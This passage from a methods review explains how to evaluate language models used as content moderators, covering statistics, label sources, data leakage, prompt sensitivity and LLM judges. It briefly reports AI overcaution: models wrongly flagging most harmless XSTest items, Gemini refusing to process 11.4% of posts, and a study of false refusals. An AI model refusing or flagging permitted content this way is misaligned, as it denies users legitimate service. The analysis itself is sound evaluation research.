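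| Policy in the prompt | Thread included | Ordinary model, correct | Fine-tuned model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names only | No | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Label names only | Yes | 71.0% | 81.5% |
| With exceptions | No | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| With exceptions | Yes | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Each change appears in four comparisons that hold the other two fixed. On average, the exceptions add 5.5 percentage points, the thread adds 2.5 and fine-tuning adds 7.5.

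The averages hide how much the effect of each change depends on the others. For the ordinary model, the thread adds one point when the prompt contains only label names and six when it contains the exceptions. That would make sense if many posts resemble the woman's quoted threat, because knowing who wrote the words matters only if the policy exempts people who quote them. Fine-tuning adds 10.5 points when the model gets only label names but 2.5 when it gets the exceptions and the thread, probably because training taught it much of what they supply. Comparing only the worst system with the best would show a gain of 14.5 points, but a platform that already used a detailed prompt and the thread would gain only 2.5 from fine-tuning.

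Majumdar and colleagues ran a smaller factorial experiment on Bluesky posts, in which they included or omitted the policy's reasons and its details. This let them see that the details helped more reliably than the reasons. Including fine-tuning in such an experiment takes more work, because a model trained with one prompt format may do badly with another, so a fair test needs a separately trained model for each format. Chance also affects training, so training should be repeated several times for each format.

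### Comparing two methods on the same posts

The 2.5-point gain in the last row amounts to 25 posts in 1,000. Suppose both models are right on 785 posts and both are wrong on 120. The fine-tuned model alone is right on 60, and the ordinary model alone is right on 35. Only those 95 posts help to show which model is better. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

Statistic = (60 − 35)² ÷ (60 + 35) = 625 ÷ 95 = 6.6

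The p-value is about 0.01, so two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.6 to 4.4 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be tiny.

A researcher who treated the two scores as coming from different sets of posts would get a p-value of about 0.15 and might dismiss the gain. That calculation ignores that most posts were easy for both models or hard for both. The result also depends on how often the models disagree. If only the fine-tuned model were right on 150 posts and only the ordinary one on 125, the gain would still be 2.5 points, but the statistic would fall to 2.3 and the p-value would rise to 0.13.

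Readers cannot do this calculation when a paper publishes only totals. On Bluesky's random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged 13 harmless posts and Gemma 4 flagged 22, but these totals don't show how many of those posts both models flagged. If Gemma flagged all 13 of Gemini's, the errors made by only one model would split 9 to 0, which is strong evidence that Gemini makes fewer of them (p ≈ 0.003). If the two sets did not overlap, the split would be 22 to 13 and the evidence would be weak (p ≈ 0.13).

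McNemar's test also assumes that the posts are independent. A model tends to be right or wrong on all the replies from one thread, or all the edited versions of one post, so researchers should treat each such group as a unit. They should also run the test separately on violations and harmless posts, because a model could gain its 25 correct decisions entirely by leaving more harmless posts alone, while catching fewer threats than before.

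### How many violations are enough?

A random sample of 1,000 posts sounds large, but the one in ModerationBench, the Bluesky benchmark, contains only about 27 violations. A model that catches 18 of them has a recall of 0.67. Wilson's formula gives the range of true values that fit such a result, where p is the observed recall, n is the number of violations and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

Interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

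If a model catches 18 of the 27 violations in a test sample, its measured recall is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.81. The model might therefore miss half of all violations or fewer than one in five. Narrowing the interval to about 0.05 on either side would take roughly 340 violations. If 2.7% of posts are violations, people would have to label about 12,600 random posts to find that many.

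People can label fewer posts by checking every post that at least one system flags and a random 5% of the rest, then counting each violation found in the random sample 20 times. But because a single violation in that sample adds 20 to the estimated total, the estimate of how many violations the systems miss stays uncertain unless the sample is large.

With so few violations, small discrepancies in a paper also matter. Majumdar and colleagues give the share of random posts that Bluesky had flagged as 0.6% in one place and 0.3% in another, and their annotators' violation rate as both 2.7% and 2.4%. They explain neither difference. The figures would fit if the researchers scored only 988 of the 1,000 posts, and the 12 they left out included three violations and three posts that Bluesky had flagged.

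This is only a guess, but if those were the same three posts, Bluesky caught six of 27 violations in the full sample rather than three of 24, and its F1 would be 0.36 instead of 0.22. The paper's headline result is that the best model nearly tripled Bluesky's score. On the full sample, the model would score less than double Bluesky's F1, whether or not it caught the three missing violations.

Many researchers avoid the shortage of violations by testing on equal numbers of violations and harmless posts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, on data balanced in this way both overall and for each group of people that the posts targeted. Balance suits a comparison between groups, since a service then faces the same mix for each. It says little about how many flags would be wrong on a platform where violations are rare.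 A study can fix this by reporting the recall R and the share F of harmless posts that the model flags. Readers can then work out precision for any prevalence π:

Precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

This still assumes that the harmless posts in the test resemble those on the platform. If the researchers picked harmless posts that mention minorities, for example, F will probably be higher than for ordinary chat.

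### Who made the reference labels?

The paper's authors labelled ModerationBench themselves, revising their guidelines while they labelled the random posts and then applying them to the harder subsets. This is a sensible way to write guidelines, but people who also design the prompts may come to read the policy as their prompts express it. Tonneau and colleagues' audit of Twitter used trained native speakers, who applied the version of the policy in force at the time of each tweet. Researchers can reduce the risk further by fixing the labels before they run any model.

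When a model supplies the labels, as in the CoPE study, the test can count that model's mistakes as correct answers. Suppose a test of 1,000 posts includes 50 quoted threats that the policy exempts, and the labelling model wrongly marks all 50 as violations. A system that repeats those mistakes can score 100%, while a system that applies the exemption perfectly scores 95%. The test would rank the worse system higher, and the scores alone would not show the error.

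### When the training and test data come from one source

In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) pooled 13 existing datasets with about 166,000 prompts, many of them requests to chatbots. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the pool to make a moderation model called GGuard, and released a test set of nearly 6,700 examples, also called GuardEval. The table compares F1 scores on that test set and on five datasets that the paper treats as outside evidence.

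| Test data | GGuard | OpenAI's moderation service | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardEval | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| PolygloToxicity | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| OLID | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| TweetEval | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| HateCheck | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average of the last five | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

GGuard leads OpenAI's service by 0.19 on GuardEval but by only 0.08 on the five outside datasets, and it comes first on only two of them. Without XSTest, which checks whether a model overreacts to harmless requests that sound dangerous, the lead on the outside datasets falls to 0.02. The paper's abstract compares GGuard only with OpenAI's service and Llama Guard. ShieldGemma came closer to GGuard on GuardEval, at 0.71, but the researchers set it aside because they considered its scores unreliable.

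A model can benefit from training data that shares a source with the test data, even if no test example appears in it. Machlovi and colleagues took the pool's labels from the original datasets without judging them again. In one of those datasets, a request for links supporting the idea that vaccines cause autism counts as safe, while "Write a dictionary of terms related to domestic violence in Paris" counts as unsafe. A model trained on that dataset can learn to reproduce such labels, whereas one trained on other data loses points for giving the more sensible answer.

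Test examples may also have leaked into training. The paper does not describe how the researchers separated training and test examples or whether they removed duplicates. Even the outside datasets may not be fully independent, because one of the 13 sources combines more than 60 hate speech datasets, which could include some of the same tweets.

A surprisingly low score needs checking. In the same paper, WildGuard, a rival model, had a macro-F1 score of 0.89 on its own dataset and 0.28 on GuardEval, which the researchers treat as a failure to generalise. But always choosing the more common of two labels would score at least 0.33. WildGuard may have given nearly everything the rarer label, or the researchers' software may have misread its answers.

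A stronger design would train on 12 of the 13 datasets, test on the remaining one, and repeat this until each dataset had been the test set. Near-duplicates would have to be removed first.

### How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, tested how rewording the policy or swapping the letters that stand for "flag" and "do not flag" affects a model's decisions. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in XSTest with the original prompt, 49% with the reworded policy and 33% with the letters swapped. On another dataset, Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged 26% of harmless items and missed 6% of violations with the original letters, but wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46% with the letters swapped. A researcher who tried only one version would have judged Gemma too strict or too lenient depending on which letter stood for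 "flag". Qwen 2.5 7B's results changed much less. All three are small models from 2024, and current models may be less sensitive to these changes, but that needs to be measured.

No style of prompt seems to solve the problem either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 50 prompts for models that grade answers and coded each prompt for six features of its wording, such as how much background comes before the task. None of the six consistently raised agreement between models.

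A reworded policy should produce the same decisions only if it means the same thing, so a test that uses several wordings needs to check that the meaning hasn't changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of decision-making outside moderation, shows one way to do this. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts, and two others judged whether the rewrite kept the meaning and constraints and whether the wording had changed enough to count as a rewrite. This left 262 pairs. The researchers also read 50 of the rewrites and found no change of meaning. They calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling whole families of related prompts, to account for items that succeed or fail together. They found no reliable shift in the behaviour of the four models they tested.

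Researchers can also improve a result without improving the method by trying several prompt wordings and reporting the best score. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 82%. If their errors were independent, the highest score on a test of 1,000 posts would be about 84.3%, and that 2.3-point increase from chance is nearly the whole gain in the earlier example. Real prompts tend to fail on the same posts, so the effect is smaller, but it still favours the method for which researchers tried more prompts. They should choose the prompt using one set of posts and report its score on another.

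*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that such choices can also corrupt research that uses models to label text. On some of its 37 labelling tasks, the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion was above 50% even though the labels had F1 scores above 0.93. This can happen when the errors are unevenly distributed. For example, if a model makes nearly all its mistakes on posts from one of two political camps, a study could find a difference in rule-breaking that doesn't exist. The paper advises researchers to document every combination of model and prompt they test, and to register their choices in advance.

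Multiverse analysis goes further by reporting the results of every reasonable combination. For the comparison between the ordinary and fine-tuned models, the researchers might list:

- four wordings of the policy with the same meaning;
- two orders for the possible answers;
- three ways to treat a refusal, as a flag, as a decision to leave the post up, or as missing;
- two sets of reference labels, one from a majority vote and one from discussion.

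That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 versions of the same study. A specification curve plots the 48 gains from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each. Suppose the fine-tuned model wins in 41 versions, with a median gain of 1.9 points and a range from −0.8 to 3.6. If all seven losses use the majority-vote labels, the claim depends on whose judgement the labels reflect. The 48 results are not independent, because they all use the same posts. Researchers could also pad the list with choices that favour their method, so they should settle the list before they see any results.

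How a study counts refusals can greatly change the recall it reports. When Majumdar and colleagues put past decisions in the prompt, Gemini refused to process 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, most often those with sexual content. If a model refused 11.4% of all violations and caught 97% of the rest, its recall would be 0.97 with refusals left out and 0.86 with refusals counted as misses.

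*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applied multiverse analysis to computational social science, including a published text-analysis study. Across its preregistered combinations, the fine-tuned language model XLM-RoBERTa failed completely in 36 cases. Researchers seldom report these failures because they usually publish only the best configuration. A much older, simpler kind of classifier did about as well as several of the neural models.

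*Safety-Flag* covers a small part of such a multiverse for moderation because it tests each change separately. Testing the changes in combination would show whether they interact. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals, combined three phrasings of a classification task with three rules for how the model may answer, making nine prompts.

### Can a model grade the explanations?

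Having people judge explanations is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask another language model to grade them. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are good at this. Its four kinds of task cover policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions, and in each a model applies written rules to the facts of a case. None involves moderation, but a moderation policy with exceptions has much the same structure as the rules in these tasks.

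In one example, a claim should be rejected because the policy doesn't cover it, but one justification gives a missed deadline as the reason, even though a valid waiver had excused the delay. A model would make the same mistake if it was right to remove the woman's post because she shared a private message, but gave the threat as its reason.

For each case, the researchers recorded the rules, conditions and evidence that a full justification needs. They counted a justification as incomplete if it omitted or contradicted any of these, even when the rest was enough to reach the right answer. Six models produced 86,784 answers with written reasoning. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst.

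Seventeen evaluators, 14 of them language models acting as judges, then scored the justifications without seeing the list of required grounds. Among correct answers, the best evaluator's AUROC for telling complete justifications from incomplete ones was 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.53 on correct answers and 0.70 when the test included wrong answers. Wrong answers always count as incomplete, so a judge can do fairly well on that test just by noticing that the decision is wrong. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 98% of the complete justifications but also 89% of the incomplete ones. A high grade from such a judge is therefore little evidence that a correct decision has a proper explanation.

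A scorer trained on the benchmark's own labels reached 0.69, compared with 0.59 for one trained only on whether answers were correct. But at the threshold the researchers used, the first scorer caught only about a third of the incomplete justifications.

The benchmark's labels are also imperfect, because a language model extracted the claims from each justification before a program checked them. When people reviewed 360 of the labels, they agreed with 84.2%. The errors were mostly complete justifications labelled as incomplete, and the process recognised only 78.5% of the justifications that people considered complete. If the same error rates held among correct answers, the true share of incomplete justifications would be about 29%, not 40%. This estimate is rough because the reviewed answers were not a simple random sample. Label errors also lower the judges' scores, but they are unlikely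 to explain why those scores are so close to guessing, because the trained scorer did much better on the same labels. However, that scorer may have partly learned patterns in the labelling errors.

Zhao and colleagues measured only what the justifications stated, so a complete justification could still misrepresent how the model reached its decision. A moderation study that uses a model as a grader should give the grader a list of the grounds each case requires. It should also include some explanations with known omissions and report how many of these the grader catches when the moderation decision is correct.

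### What should a study report?

A reader needs at least these facts to judge a claim about a moderation method:

- the full policy and prompt, the model's exact version, its settings and the dates of the test;
- where the posts came from, how the researchers chose them, and how many broke the policy;
- who made the reference labels, what they could see, how often they disagreed, and whether they finished before the models ran;
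- the number of violations caught and missed and of harmless posts flagged and left up, with intervals, for each language and type of violation;
- for any comparison, the number of posts on which each method alone was right;
- the number of refusals and unusable answers, and how the scores treat them;
- every model, prompt and threshold the researchers tried, and the data they used to choose among them;
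- any overlap in source between the training and test data, and how the researchers removed duplicates;
- for rationales, whether the test measured faithfulness, agreement with the policy or usefulness, and the error rate of any model that graded them;
- for effects on people, who took part, how the researchers assigned the explanations, and separate results for mistaken decisions.
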